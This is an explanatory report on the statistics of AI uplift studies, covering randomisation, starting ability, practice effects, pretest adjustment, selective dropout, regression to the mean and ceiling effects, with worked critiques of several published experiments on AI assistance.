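# Matching practice time and starting ability in studies of how much AI helps people

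## What does an AI uplift study compare, and what has to be equal?

An AI uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an artificial intelligence system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The task may be fixing faulty software, answering a legal question, planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a test computer network. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on text to answer questions and write prose or code. AI companies and governments use these studies to help decide whether a model is safe to release and under what conditions.

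*Uplift* is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated alternative such as internet search only. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word a misnomer because the change can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad RAND definition, which covers any increase in human performance from AI access, with the British government's narrower one, which covers the help an AI might give to people planning real harm. OpenAI has also used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the next, which doesn't involve human performance. The broad definition suits this report if "increase" is replaced with "change".

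### The parts of a study

An *arm* is one of the groups or conditions to which researchers assign people or tasks. Most uplift studies have at least two. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers running them, and 15 were randomised trials with an AI arm and a control arm. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for instance, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, about half with AI tools and the rest without. The *outcome* is what the researchers measure at the end, such as the share of challenges solved or the minutes taken.

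The *control condition* is what people in the comparison arm may use. It is rarely nothing. Scale Labs compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and other studies allow the control arm to consult human experts or use other software. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, came along. An uplift figure for Copilot therefore depends on whether the control arm kept its autocomplete. (The literature often calls the control arm a "baseline", and uses the same word for scores taken before the experiment starts, so a reader has to check which one is meant.)

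A study's *estimand*, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, should specify whose performance is measured, after how much practice, and compared with what. Drug regulators adopted a formal version in 2019. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* explains that it usually has five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint, the way of summarising the difference, and the handling of events that interrupt the plan, such as a patient switching drugs. An uplift study might take novice programmers, compare an AI assistant plus web search with web search alone, count the bugs fixed in two hours, report the difference between the two averages, and set a rule for control participants who secretly open a chatbot. The regulators' list has no separate entry for practice, but uplift studies need one because the same assistant may help a person little on the first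 day and a good deal after six months.

### Two outcomes for each person

Every estimand of this kind relies on what statisticians call the potential outcomes framework. Each participant has two possible scores on the same task at the same moment, one with the AI and one without it. The effect of the AI on her is her score with it minus her score without it. Researchers can observe only one of these scores, because she either has the AI on that occasion or does not. Testing her twice does not fully solve the problem, because the first attempt gives her practice for the second.

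Suppose, with invented numbers, that an all-knowing observer could write down both scores for four programmers.

| Programmer | Score with AI | Score without AI | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 85 | −5 |
| D | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Average | 67.5 | 62.5 | +5 |

The true average effect is 5 points. A real study records only one score in each row, so its estimate depends on who gets the AI. If A and C get it, they average 75 against 52.5 for B and D, and the AI appears to raise scores by 22.5 points. If B and D get it instead, the AI appears to lower scores by 12.5 points. The AI and the people are the same in both cases, but the stronger pair, A and C, has the AI only in the first.

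### Ability, task practice and tool practice

A *confound* is a difference between the arms, other than the AI, that also affects the outcome. Three confounds are common in uplift research and easy to confuse with one another.

*Starting ability* is how well a person does the task without AI before the study's practice or treatment begins, so it includes what they learned in earlier years. *Task practice* is experience in doing the task, whatever the tool. A participant who debugs thirty programs during a study gets more of it than one who debugs ten. *Tool practice* is experience in using a given tool for the task, such as learning how to phrase a request to an AI assistant and when to distrust the reply. A veteran programmer may have plenty of task practice and no tool practice with an AI, while a student may have the reverse.

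Practice matters more for language models than for most tools because the results depend heavily on what the user types and how she interprets the answer. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the technology. If the study's arms differ in this proficiency, the difference confounds the comparison.

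### A gap without an effect

All three differences can arise at once when people choose their own arm. Imagine a company that wants to know whether an AI assistant improves debugging. It finds 100 employees who already use the assistant and 100 who do not, and gives everyone a test without AI, scored out of 100. The users average 60 and the non-users 50, perhaps because keener programmers took up the tool first. Over the next month, the users work through 30 practice problems each and the non-users through 10. Suppose that every ten problems add 2 points to a person's score, with or without the assistant, and that the assistant itself adds nothing. The users then take the final test with the assistant, while the non-users take it without.

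| Source of points | AI users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ability | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Practice during the month | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final score | 66 | 52 | 14 |

The assistant's users would still have scored 66 if someone had taken it away on the morning of the test, so the company is wrong to conclude from the scores of 66 and 52 that its assistant adds 14 points. In general, the observed gap between two groups is the average effect of the AI on those who had it, plus the difference there would have been between the groups if neither had had it. Here the AI's effect is zero and the difference without it is 14 points.

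Subtracting each group's first test score from its last removes only part of the spurious uplift. The users gained 6 points and the non-users 2, which leaves 4 points, all from practice at the task. The users' months of experience with the tool add nothing to the gap in this example because the tool has no effect. If the assistant worked, that experience would probably make it look more helpful than a newcomer would find it.

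Researchers usually restate such a gap as an *effect size*, so that they can compare tests with different scales. The common measure, *d*, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation in each group is 20 points, a 14-point gap gives a *d* of 14/20, or 0.7. If participants' scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same gap gives a *d* of 1.4. A large *d* can therefore come from a uniform group of participants as well as from a powerful tool, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also reporting the result in its original units.

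Both that document and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide to reporting medical trials, also call for a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate that reflects chance in who ended up in the sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the invented company, the interval runs from about 8.5 to 19.5 points, well above zero, even though the assistant has no effect. The interval is calculated correctly, but it describes the gap between two kinds of employee. It accounts for chance in the sampling but not for confounds, so recruiting ten thousand employees would narrow it without removing the error that the confounds cause.

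### What random assignment equalises

Letting chance decide who gets the AI prevents self-selection. If the company had drawn lots among its 200 employees, both arms would have had similar proportions of keen and reluctant programmers, and each arm would have averaged about 55 on the first test. Randomisation also makes the arms similar in everything else that precedes the draw, including past task practice, past experience with AI, and traits that no one thought to measure. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* calls such groups exchangeable, meaning that apart from the treatment they are comparable in every respect that could influence the outcome.

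The guarantee holds on average over many possible draws. There are six ways to give the AI to two of the four programmers in the earlier table, and the six apparent effects range from −12.5 to +22.5. Their mean is exactly 5, the true value, but none of the six equals 5. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* notes that real trials can still end up with unequal arms by chance, even when properly randomised. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* gives an extreme example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin toss assigns two patients to different arms, so the arms differ in every way the patients do, however the coin lands.

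Chance differences in average starting ability between the arms tend to be smaller in larger studies. With *n* people in each arm, the typical difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The median study in the set that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With two equal arms, a study of that size has a typical imbalance of 0.19, and the 95% interval around an estimated *d* extends about 0.37 on either side. An estimated *d* of 0.3 from such a study is therefore compatible with an effect of zero, even if the researchers did everything right.

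Larger samples reduce chance imbalance but not differences that arise after random assignment, which can happen in many ways in an uplift study. Suppose the company randomises properly but also sends the AI arm on a course in using the assistant, and the course includes 20 extra debugging problems. The AI arm now finishes 4 points ahead, even though the assistant is still useless. The experiment has correctly measured the combined effect of the assistant and the course, but it would be wrong to credit the assistant alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against this bundling, and against giving the AI arm a structured workflow that the control arm lacks. Medical trials have the same problem when one group of patients gets more attention from nurses, and Hopewell and colleagues ask trialists to report what other care each group received.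 The equivalent in an uplift study is to report each arm's training, time and outside help.

Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of people who have and have not used AI before, but it does not make the arms equally practised with the tools they are about to use. People in a control arm restricted to web search have used it for years, while many in the AI arm may be using their tool for the first time. How much training the AI arm needs to correct this depends on whether the study aims to estimate AI's effect for beginners or for experienced users.

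Participants may also drop out. If the control participants who find the task hardest leave, those who remain are stronger than the group formed by random assignment. This makes the AI's apparent effect smaller, because a stronger control arm narrows the gap between the arms. *Principles and Guidelines* mistakenly says it would inflate the effect. Control participants may also use a chatbot on their own, which again makes the arms more alike than intended.

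Time is harder to handle because the AI itself can change it. Participants with an assistant may finish early and stop, or they may enjoy the work more and continue for longer. If they work longer and score higher as a result, the extra hours are a difference between the arms, but access to the AI caused them. Those hours count as part of the effect if the question is what happens when a firm hands out the assistant, but not if the question is what the assistant adds to an hour of work. Random assignment directly supports an estimate of the first effect, while estimating the second requires either a design that holds time equal or further assumptions.

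### Working with the AI and working after it has gone

The outcome also needs to be defined carefully. *Assisted performance* is how well people do while the AI is available, and *unaided skill* is how well they do after it is taken away. A student might solve nine out of ten exercises with an assistant and four out of ten alone the following week. These scores are compatible because they measure different outcomes.

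To measure assisted performance, researchers let the AI arm use its tool during the final test while the control arm works without it. To measure a change in unaided skill, they let one arm practise with the AI and the other without it, then give both arms the same test without AI. The amount of task practice is harder to determine in the second design, because a student whose assistant writes the answer may finish an exercise without practising much.

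Studies that end while participants still have access to the AI cannot measure unaided skill. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of an outcome measured straight after a two-hour session with an AI, which leaves open whether any skill remains after access ends. An evaluator worried about a would-be attacker can reasonably assume that the attacker will use the model throughout, and so needs to measure assisted performance, but a school that examines its pupils without AI needs to measure unaided skill.

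## How do differences in starting ability distort the result, and how are they removed?

The groups in a study can start out unequal because participants choose their own group, because random assignment happens to put more able people in one group, or because researchers exclude people after assignment. Random assignment prevents self-selection, as in the invented company where the keener programmers had already taken up the assistant. Chance imbalances and later exclusions can still distort the results of a randomised trial.

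### Chance differences in small samples

Suppose 40 people take a *pretest*, a test of starting ability that everyone takes under the same conditions before AI access differs, and are then randomly split into two arms of 20. By the √(2/*n*) rule, the gap between the arms' average pretest scores has a standard deviation of √(2/20), or about 0.32 of the standard deviation of individual scores. About one random split in five produces a gap above 0.40 standard deviations of individual scores, and one in twenty produces a gap above 0.62. Egbewale, Lewis and Sim (2014), in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, used the √(2/*n*) rule to set realistic imbalances in their simulations of 126 kinds of medical trial.

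Such a gap shifts the estimated effect by ρ times its size, where ρ is the correlation between pretest and outcome. If the two are unrelated, even a large gap does not shift the estimate. At a correlation of 0.7, a gap of 0.32 shifts the estimated *d* by about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.2 conventionally called a small effect. In a study of 110 people, the median size among the uplift studies discussed earlier, the typical shift is still 0.13.

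### Measuring ability before the AI arrives

People should ideally take the pretest before they know which arm they are in, since someone who expects help later may not try as hard now.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars aside to free a red one. The researchers randomly assigned 66 people to three arms of 22. One arm had no help, and the others could get moves from a puzzle-solving program, either by pressing a button or automatically after a pause. Everyone solved two baseline puzzles unaided, to measure starting ability, and then five more under their arm's conditions. But the assisted arms had already solved a practice puzzle with the program, so it could already have affected their baseline scores. One puzzle probably did little harm, though putting the baseline first would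 have removed the doubt.

The pretest also has to predict the outcome. Players in the Rush Hour experiment began each puzzle with a $3 budget that shrank with every second and every assisted move. The amount they had left after the baseline puzzles strongly predicted the amount they had left after the main ones. The precision of their baseline moves did not significantly predict their later precision (p = 0.098), so it was less useful for adjusting for differences in skill.

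A pretest measures people before the treatment can affect them, but taking it may change how they respond. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off formally in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A debugging pretest, for instance, is also a short session of debugging practice. Both arms take it, so the comparison stays fair, but the result then describes people who have just practised.

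If researchers have pretest scores before they assign people to arms, they can use *stratified randomisation*, which assigns people at random separately within groups of similar ability or experience. With 40 people, they could rank everyone by pretest score, divide the ranking into four bands of ten, and randomly assign five people from each band to each arm. If the scores follow a bell curve, this reduces the typical gap between the arms from 0.32 standard deviations to about 0.12. Even using two bands, split at the median, reduces it to about 0.19. Stratifying is harder when participants sign up one at a time, because the researchers have to fix the bands in advance and keep the arms balanced within each band as people join.

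### Adjusting for the pretest

Stratification leaves some imbalance within the bands, and Egbewale and colleagues report a general consensus that the analysis should adjust for important baseline measures whatever happened at the draw. The usual method is a regression, which statisticians call analysis of covariance or ANCOVA:

final score = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × pretest + error

Here AI is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the rest. The coefficient *c* is the number of points by which the final score tends to rise for each extra pretest point among people in the same arm. The coefficient *b* is the estimated effect of the AI, the expected difference between two people who had the same pretest score but different arms. In terms of averages,

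*b* = (gap in final scores) − *c* × (gap in pretest scores).

If the AI arm starts 4 points ahead and finishes 8 points ahead, and *c* is 0.7, the adjusted effect is 8 − (0.7 × 4), or 5.2 points.

Adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. With 20 people per arm, the unadjusted *d* has a typical error of 0.32, or a variance of about 0.10. If the correlation ρ between pretest and outcome is 0.7, the pretest gap contributes 0.22², or about 0.05, of that variance. Adjustment removes that part, which is about half the total. In general, it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², which is 0.51 when ρ is 0.7.

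The same factor applies to the number of people a study needs. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the formula

*n* per arm = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/δ² × (1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. For the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per arm without a pretest and about 32 with one that correlates 0.7 with the outcome. The median study of 110 people would be as precise as an unadjusted study of about 216. A poor pretest buys much less, since a correlation of 0.3 cuts the required sample by only 9%.

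### Subtracting the pretest, and Lord's paradox

Many studies instead subtract each person's pretest from her final score and compare the average gains, which is the same as setting *c* to 1. The table shows what happens when the AI has no effect but the AI arm starts 0.32 standard deviations ahead by luck. The last two columns give the sample size each method needs to match the precision of an unadjusted comparison of 100 people. Regression gives an average estimate of zero in every row.

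| Correlation of pretest and outcome | Apparent effect, no adjustment | Apparent effect, subtraction | People needed, regression | People needed, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.09 | −0.22 | 91 | 140 |
| 0.5 | +0.16 | −0.16 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.7 | +0.22 | −0.09 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.9 | +0.28 | −0.03 | 19 | 20 |

Subtracting starting scores overcorrects because gains depend on where people started. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the gain always correlates with the starting score, usually negatively. Part of the reason is regression to the mean, in which people with an extreme score on one noisy test tend to score nearer the average on the next. An arm that starts ahead by luck therefore tends to gain less, even if both arms get the same treatment.

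In a randomised trial, the choice between comparing gains and using regression to adjust for starting scores mostly affects precision, because, as *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) points out, both methods estimate the same effect. When people have sorted themselves into groups, the two methods can give different answers however large the sample. This problem is now known as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967 with an imaginary university that weighed its students in September and again in June. The average weight of the men and of the women stayed the same, so a comparison of gains found no difference between the sexes. A regression, however, found that men gained more than women of the same starting weight.

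Either method can mislead, and a noisy pretest can cause regression to do so. Suppose a company's AI users average 60 on both tests, its non-users average 50 on both, and the AI has no effect. Suppose also that *c* is 0.7 only because the pretest is noisy. Subtraction correctly gives an effect of zero. Regression removes only 7 points of the users' 10-point head start and counts the other 3 as an effect of the AI.

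Now suppose the company gives the assistant to everyone who scored below 50. These employees averaged 40 and the others 60, and if the AI has no effect, their next averages are 43 and 57. Subtraction gives an effect of 6 points, because the group with the assistant rose by 3 and the other fell by 3. Regression with a *c* of 0.7 correctly gives zero, because the company assigned the assistant by pretest score alone.

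Statisticians still disagree about what to conclude from this. Many, including Judea Pearl, think the two methods answer different questions. Tennant and colleagues argue that both can in principle answer the same question, but are biased in opposite directions when the assumptions fail. On either view, we can't tell which answer is right from the scores alone, because that depends on why people ended up in their groups and what would have happened to them without the AI. An uplift study avoids this problem if it assigns people at random and then adjusts by regression.

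### Dropping people after assignment

Neither method repairs a study that removes different kinds of people from its two arms. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, describe this as a typical mistake in experiments. It can happen when a study excludes people based on a *post-treatment variable*, which is something measured after assignment that the AI can change. For example, if only one arm has AI during practice, excluding people for low scores on practice problems undoes the balance that randomisation created.

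This happened in the first of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu, Christian and colleagues. They recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave them 12 practice problems with fractions. The 191 people in the AI arm had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, in a sidebar, while the 163 in the control arm worked alone. The researchers had supplied the assistant with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both arms the same three problems to solve unaided. The AI arm solved 57% of them and the control arm 73%, an effect size of *d* = −0.42. The AI arm also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

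These figures exclude anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The exclusions cut the AI arm from 191 people to 185, a loss of 3%, and the control arm from 163 to 122, a loss of 25%. Someone who could not add fractions would probably fail the practice screen in the control arm, but could pass it in the AI arm by copying the assistant's answers. Unmotivated participants could do the same, and pay did not depend on correct answers. The control arm therefore lost many of its weakest and least motivated members before the final comparison, while the AI arm kept most of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the gap.

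*Lee bounds* show how much selective dropout could distort a result when a trial loses more people from one arm than from the other. The analyst trims the arm that kept more people until the retention rates match, first assuming that the surplus people were its worst performers and then that they were its best. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used this method when 86% of participants finished in an arm with a demanding briefing and 92% finished in a comparison arm. The observed effect was 0.23 and its bounds were 0.05 and 0.43, both above zero, so selective dropout alone could not explain the result.

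The fractions experiment does worse on this check. Matching retention rates between its two arms means removing about 42 of the 185 people left in the AI arm. If those 42 were the lowest scorers, the rest averaged about 73% on the final problems, the same as the control arm, and the deficit disappears. If they were the highest scorers, the rest averaged 44% and the deficit grows to 29 points. In a less extreme case, where the 42 averaged 30%, which seems plausible for people who struggle with fractions, the deficit would be 8 points, half the published figure.

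### What changed when a pretest did the screening

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone began with three easy fraction problems without AI and saw the instructions for their arm only afterwards. The researchers excluded people who solved none of the three or failed an attention check. Each arm lost 41 people (11.7% of the AI arm and 12.9% of the control arm). On the final test, the AI arm solved 71% of the problems and the control arm 77% (*d* = −0.19, 95% interval −0.36 to −0.03). The difference in skipping shrank to 10% in the AI arm against 7% in the control arm and was no longer statistically significant.

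Chance could explain the fall between the two estimates, so we can't conclude that a fair screen removed half of the effect. The estimates differ by 0.23, and the published intervals imply a 95% interval for that difference of about −0.06 to 0.52.

The experiments also differed in much besides the screen:

- The control arm in Experiment 2 had a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, which disappeared before the final test just as the assistant did. The researchers added it so that both arms would lose something.
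- Everyone had just done three problems unaided and seen the solutions, including a division much like one on the final test. The AI arm in Experiment 1 had no such refresher.
- The instructions now encouraged control participants to use pen and paper and take their time, and told the AI arm that it could ask for hints, answers or solutions. In Experiment 1 they had asked the AI arm to try to use the assistant to work through the problems.
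- There were 11 practice problems, some of them new, instead of 12, and the participants were a fresh sample at a slightly higher rate of pay per session.

The scores suggest that some of this mattered. The control arm lost a smaller share of its members in Experiment 2, so it probably kept more of its weak ones, yet its average rose from 73% to 77%. The AI arm's average rose by 14 points. If Experiment 1 had also excluded 11.7% of its AI arm, that arm's average would have risen only from 57% to about 63%, even if every extra person removed had scored zero. The new screen therefore can't explain the other 8 points. The pretest refresher probably contributed, though the experiments don't isolate its effect.

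Liu and colleagues used the pretest to exclude people but not to adjust the main comparison, which is a plain *t*-test on the final scores. Adjustment would probably have changed the estimate only slightly, because the pretest averages calculated from the published figures are about 74% in the AI arm and 76% in the control arm. It could have narrowed the confidence interval, which only just excludes zero.

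In an appendix they check whether the small remaining difference in losses matters, by keeping only people who solved all three pretest problems. The AI arm then solved 78% of the final problems and the control arm 85% (p = 0.03). This filter does not repeat the mistake of Experiment 1, because the AI could not have affected the pretest. However, removing 207 of 349 people from the AI arm and 173 of 318 from the control arm should leave 142 and 145, but the appendix reports 143 and 140. If five control participants are missing, including them could lower that arm's average by about 3 points at most, which would weaken the result without reversing it.

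### A reading test, and people who leave

The third experiment tested reading comprehension instead of fractions, with 201 new participants, a one-question pretest and five practice questions. After exclusions, 85 people remained in the AI arm and 83 in the control arm. The AI arm answered 76% of the three final questions correctly and the control arm 89%, a *d* of −0.42. This deficit was as large as the one in Experiment 1, even though participants were screened before they had access to the AI. However, the task was different, and the interval for *d* is wide, from −0.73 to −0.11. A single pretest question is also a weak measure of reading ability.

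Liu and colleagues reran this comparison without the two lowest scorers in the AI arm, which left 83 people in each arm. The AI arm still did worse, at 78% against 89%. Removing those two people favoured the AI arm, so two very weak participants do not explain the deficit. However, arms of equal size can still differ in ability.

People who quit partway through may also make the groups unequal. Across the three experiments, the AI arms had 644 members before exclusions and the control arms had 578. If a fair coin assigned each person, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so it may be luck. Or some control participants may have found the work tedious and left before the researchers counted them, in which case those who stayed were probably keener than average. The paper doesn't report how many people started and left.

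*The Online Laboratory* (2010) warns that this kind of dropout is especially common online, where participants can see what their arm involves before deciding whether to continue. It suggests first giving everyone a tedious but well-paid task and randomising only those who finish it, so that people likely to quit do so before they are assigned to an arm.

Excluding people who fail attention checks before random assignment also doesn't upset the balance between arms, but it changes whose performance the study measures. In the simulations in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026), keeping everyone understated the effect on attentive people, and keeping only those who passed three imperfect checks also gave a biased estimate of that effect.

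### Self-selection inside a randomised trial

Even after random assignment, self-selection can return if researchers split an arm by what its members chose to do. People in the AI arm of Experiment 2 reported at the end how they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Solved on final test | Change from pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | −10 points |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
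| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control arm | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

Copying answers may damage skill while asking for hints does not, as the table suggests, but random assignment determined only who had the assistant, not how they used it. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not necessarily causal. They also note that the four groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, and infer that everyone began with similar skill and motivation.

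The results of the 37 people who ignored the assistant cast doubt on that inference. Neither they nor the control arm used AI, yet they outscored the control arm by 12 points, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Most likely, people who turn down answers are better at fractions, or more willing to work at them, in ways that three easy questions did not detect. People who asked for answers may likewise have already been weaker or less interested, so their 65% result does not show whether the assistant harmed them.

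## Does AI help weaker performers more, or does the analysis make it look so?

Researchers can study who benefits from AI by grouping people by their ability before they had it, instead of by how they chose to use it. Several well-known studies did this and concluded that AI helps weak performers most. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, calls this the "great equalizer" narrative, in which AI improves the performance of the weakest and leaves that of the strongest roughly unchanged. If the claim is true, the uplift measured in novices overstates what experts would gain. Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an *interaction*, and several errors in analysis can make one appear where none exists.

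The studies that established the claim tested models that later ones have long since overtaken. The largest is *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that newer and less-skilled agents benefited while the most skilled gained little. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by up to 35% in the lowest fifth of agents, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary quoted by the website Lenz.

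### Why low scorers improve without any help

Any test score mixes skill with luck, such as a familiar question or a generous marker. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.6, scores follow a bell curve, and researchers split the group at the median. The lower half averages 0.80 standard deviations below the mean. Only 60% of that shortfall is lasting, so on an equivalent second test the same people average 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.48, below. Their average has risen by 0.32 standard deviations without any treatment, and the upper half's has fallen by the same amount. The gap between the halves has shrunk by 0.64, although nobody's skill has changed.

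Regression to the mean makes almost any tool appear to help weaker performers more if analysts compare people's later scores with their own earlier ones. If researchers use a pretest to split participants into lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves, they can avoid this problem by comparing the AI arm with the control arm within each half, because low scorers in the control arm rebound too.

The most quoted figures about management consultants come from a comparison that is exposed to this problem. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did an assessment task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on prompting. In one experiment, 385 consultants developed new products, a task that suited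 the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better than the control group's. Consultants who scored below average on the assessment improved by 43% and those above average by 17%, "compared to their own scores".

An AI that helps everyone equally can still produce the published gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. Regression to the mean inflates the first figure and deflates the second. Percentages widen the gap further, because one extra point is a 25% gain for someone who started at 4 and a 20% gain for someone who started at 5. If the AI adds exactly 1.2 points to everyone's score on an invented scale with an average of 4.3, a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, the lower half goes from 3.5 to 5.0, a gain of 43%, and the upper half goes from 5.1 to 6.0, a gain of 17%.

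The real scores need not have looked like this, and AI may well have helped the weaker consultants more, but the percentages are not enough to establish that. The control arm took the same assessment, so the experiment collected the data needed for a protected comparison. The paper has since appeared in a journal. An online summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives the gains in that version as 31% and 11% without stating what they are relative to. Harvard Business School puts the overall quality gain in that version at about 32%. The overall gain is still valid because it compares randomised arms. The finding that strong consultants benefited probably holds too, because regression to the mean would tend to lower their later scores.

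### A protected comparison in professional writing

Noy and Zhang offer firmer support for the claim in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals and gave each of them two writing tasks from their own field, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half registered for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The control group registered for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Professionals who did not know who had used AI graded the work from 1 to 7.

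In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the control group took 27 minutes on average to finish the second task. The AI group finished 11 minutes sooner and scored 0.45 standard deviations higher. For a fifth of participants, Noy and Zhang fixed the time at exactly 15 minutes per task. Among these participants, the AI group's advantage was 0.33 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With only about 90 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.4.

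The grade on the first task works as a pretest. Its correlation with the second grade was 0.41 in the control arm and 0.14 in the AI arm. If ChatGPT had added the same amount to everyone's grade, the correlation would have been about the same in both arms. The table uses these correlations to estimate the change in grade for a weak and a strong writer, in standard deviations, assuming that grades had the same spread on both tasks and in both arms.

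| Comparison | Writer 1 SD below average at first | Writer 1 SD above average at first | Apparent advantage to the weak writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm, against own first grade | +0.59 | −0.59 | 1.18 |
| AI arm, against own first grade | +1.31 | −0.41 | 1.72 |
| AI arm against control arm | +0.72 | +0.18 | 0.54 |

In the AI arm, weak writers' advantage was 1.72 standard deviations, but about two-thirds of that also appeared in the control arm, where most people had no AI. The remaining 0.54 is a real difference in effect, and it could be an underestimate. Two graders' marks for the same piece of writing correlated at only 0.44 on average, so some writers with low first grades were good writers who had been graded too harshly. Counting them as weak makes the weak and strong groups look more alike than they are.

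Selective dropout is a smaller worry. In the AI group, 11% of participants dropped out, compared with 6% in the control group, but Noy and Zhang calculated Lee bounds and found that their main results held.

The gap between weak and strong writers narrowed largely because people submitted ChatGPT's writing. A third of the AI group said they submitted its first output unedited, and those who edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes doing so. Graders also marked ChatGPT's raw output separately, and participants who used ChatGPT got no better grades than that output did. Weak writers gained most because they started furthest below the quality of ChatGPT's output. The result concerns performance with AI help and doesn't show whether anyone became a better writer.

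### When the scale runs out

A test with a maximum score can also make AI seem to help weaker performers more. If weak participants solve four of ten problems alone and strong ones solve nine, an assistant that would help anyone solve three more raises the weak to seven, but the strong can only reach ten. The measured gains are three and one, although the assistant is equally useful to both groups. A control arm does not remove this *ceiling effect*, because the difference in scores is accurate but leaves out any benefit beyond the maximum. Conversely, if a test is so hard that novices solve nothing even with AI, AI appears to help only experts.

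On Noy and Zhang's 7-point scale, a writer who already earns a 6 has little room to improve. Among people given AI, those with high first grades stayed at about the same level, while those with low ones rose by one or two points. Time has no such ceiling, and both groups saved about the same amount, roughly ten minutes. A longer scale might have shown strong writers improving too, but the limit may instead have been GPT-3.5 itself, since people changed little of its text.

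Researchers can detect a ceiling by reporting how many people in each group reached the top mark. They can avoid it by including some tasks that even strong participants fail when using AI.

### Customer support, then and now

The study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is harder to classify. The company introduced its assistant gradually rather than assigning it at random, so the study compares agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it. An agent whose productivity was low just before she received the assistant may have had a few bad months and would have recovered without it. Ranking the comparison agents by their productivity over the same months would help avoid mistaking that recovery for an effect of the assistant.

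The same pattern appeared when the researchers ranked agents by experience. This ranking avoids regression to the mean, because time in the job is not a noisy measure like a test score. But new agents learn quickly with or without AI, so only a comparison with equally new colleagues who lack the assistant can separate its effect from that of practice. Regression to the mean and fast early learning are such different problems that they are unlikely to produce the same false pattern, so the direction of the finding is fairly credible, though the 35% figure is less certain.

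A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provides a stronger test. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some after-sales agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Agents could use, change or ignore the drafts. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings from before the experiment and estimated the AI's effect within each fifth, which protects the results from regression to the mean.

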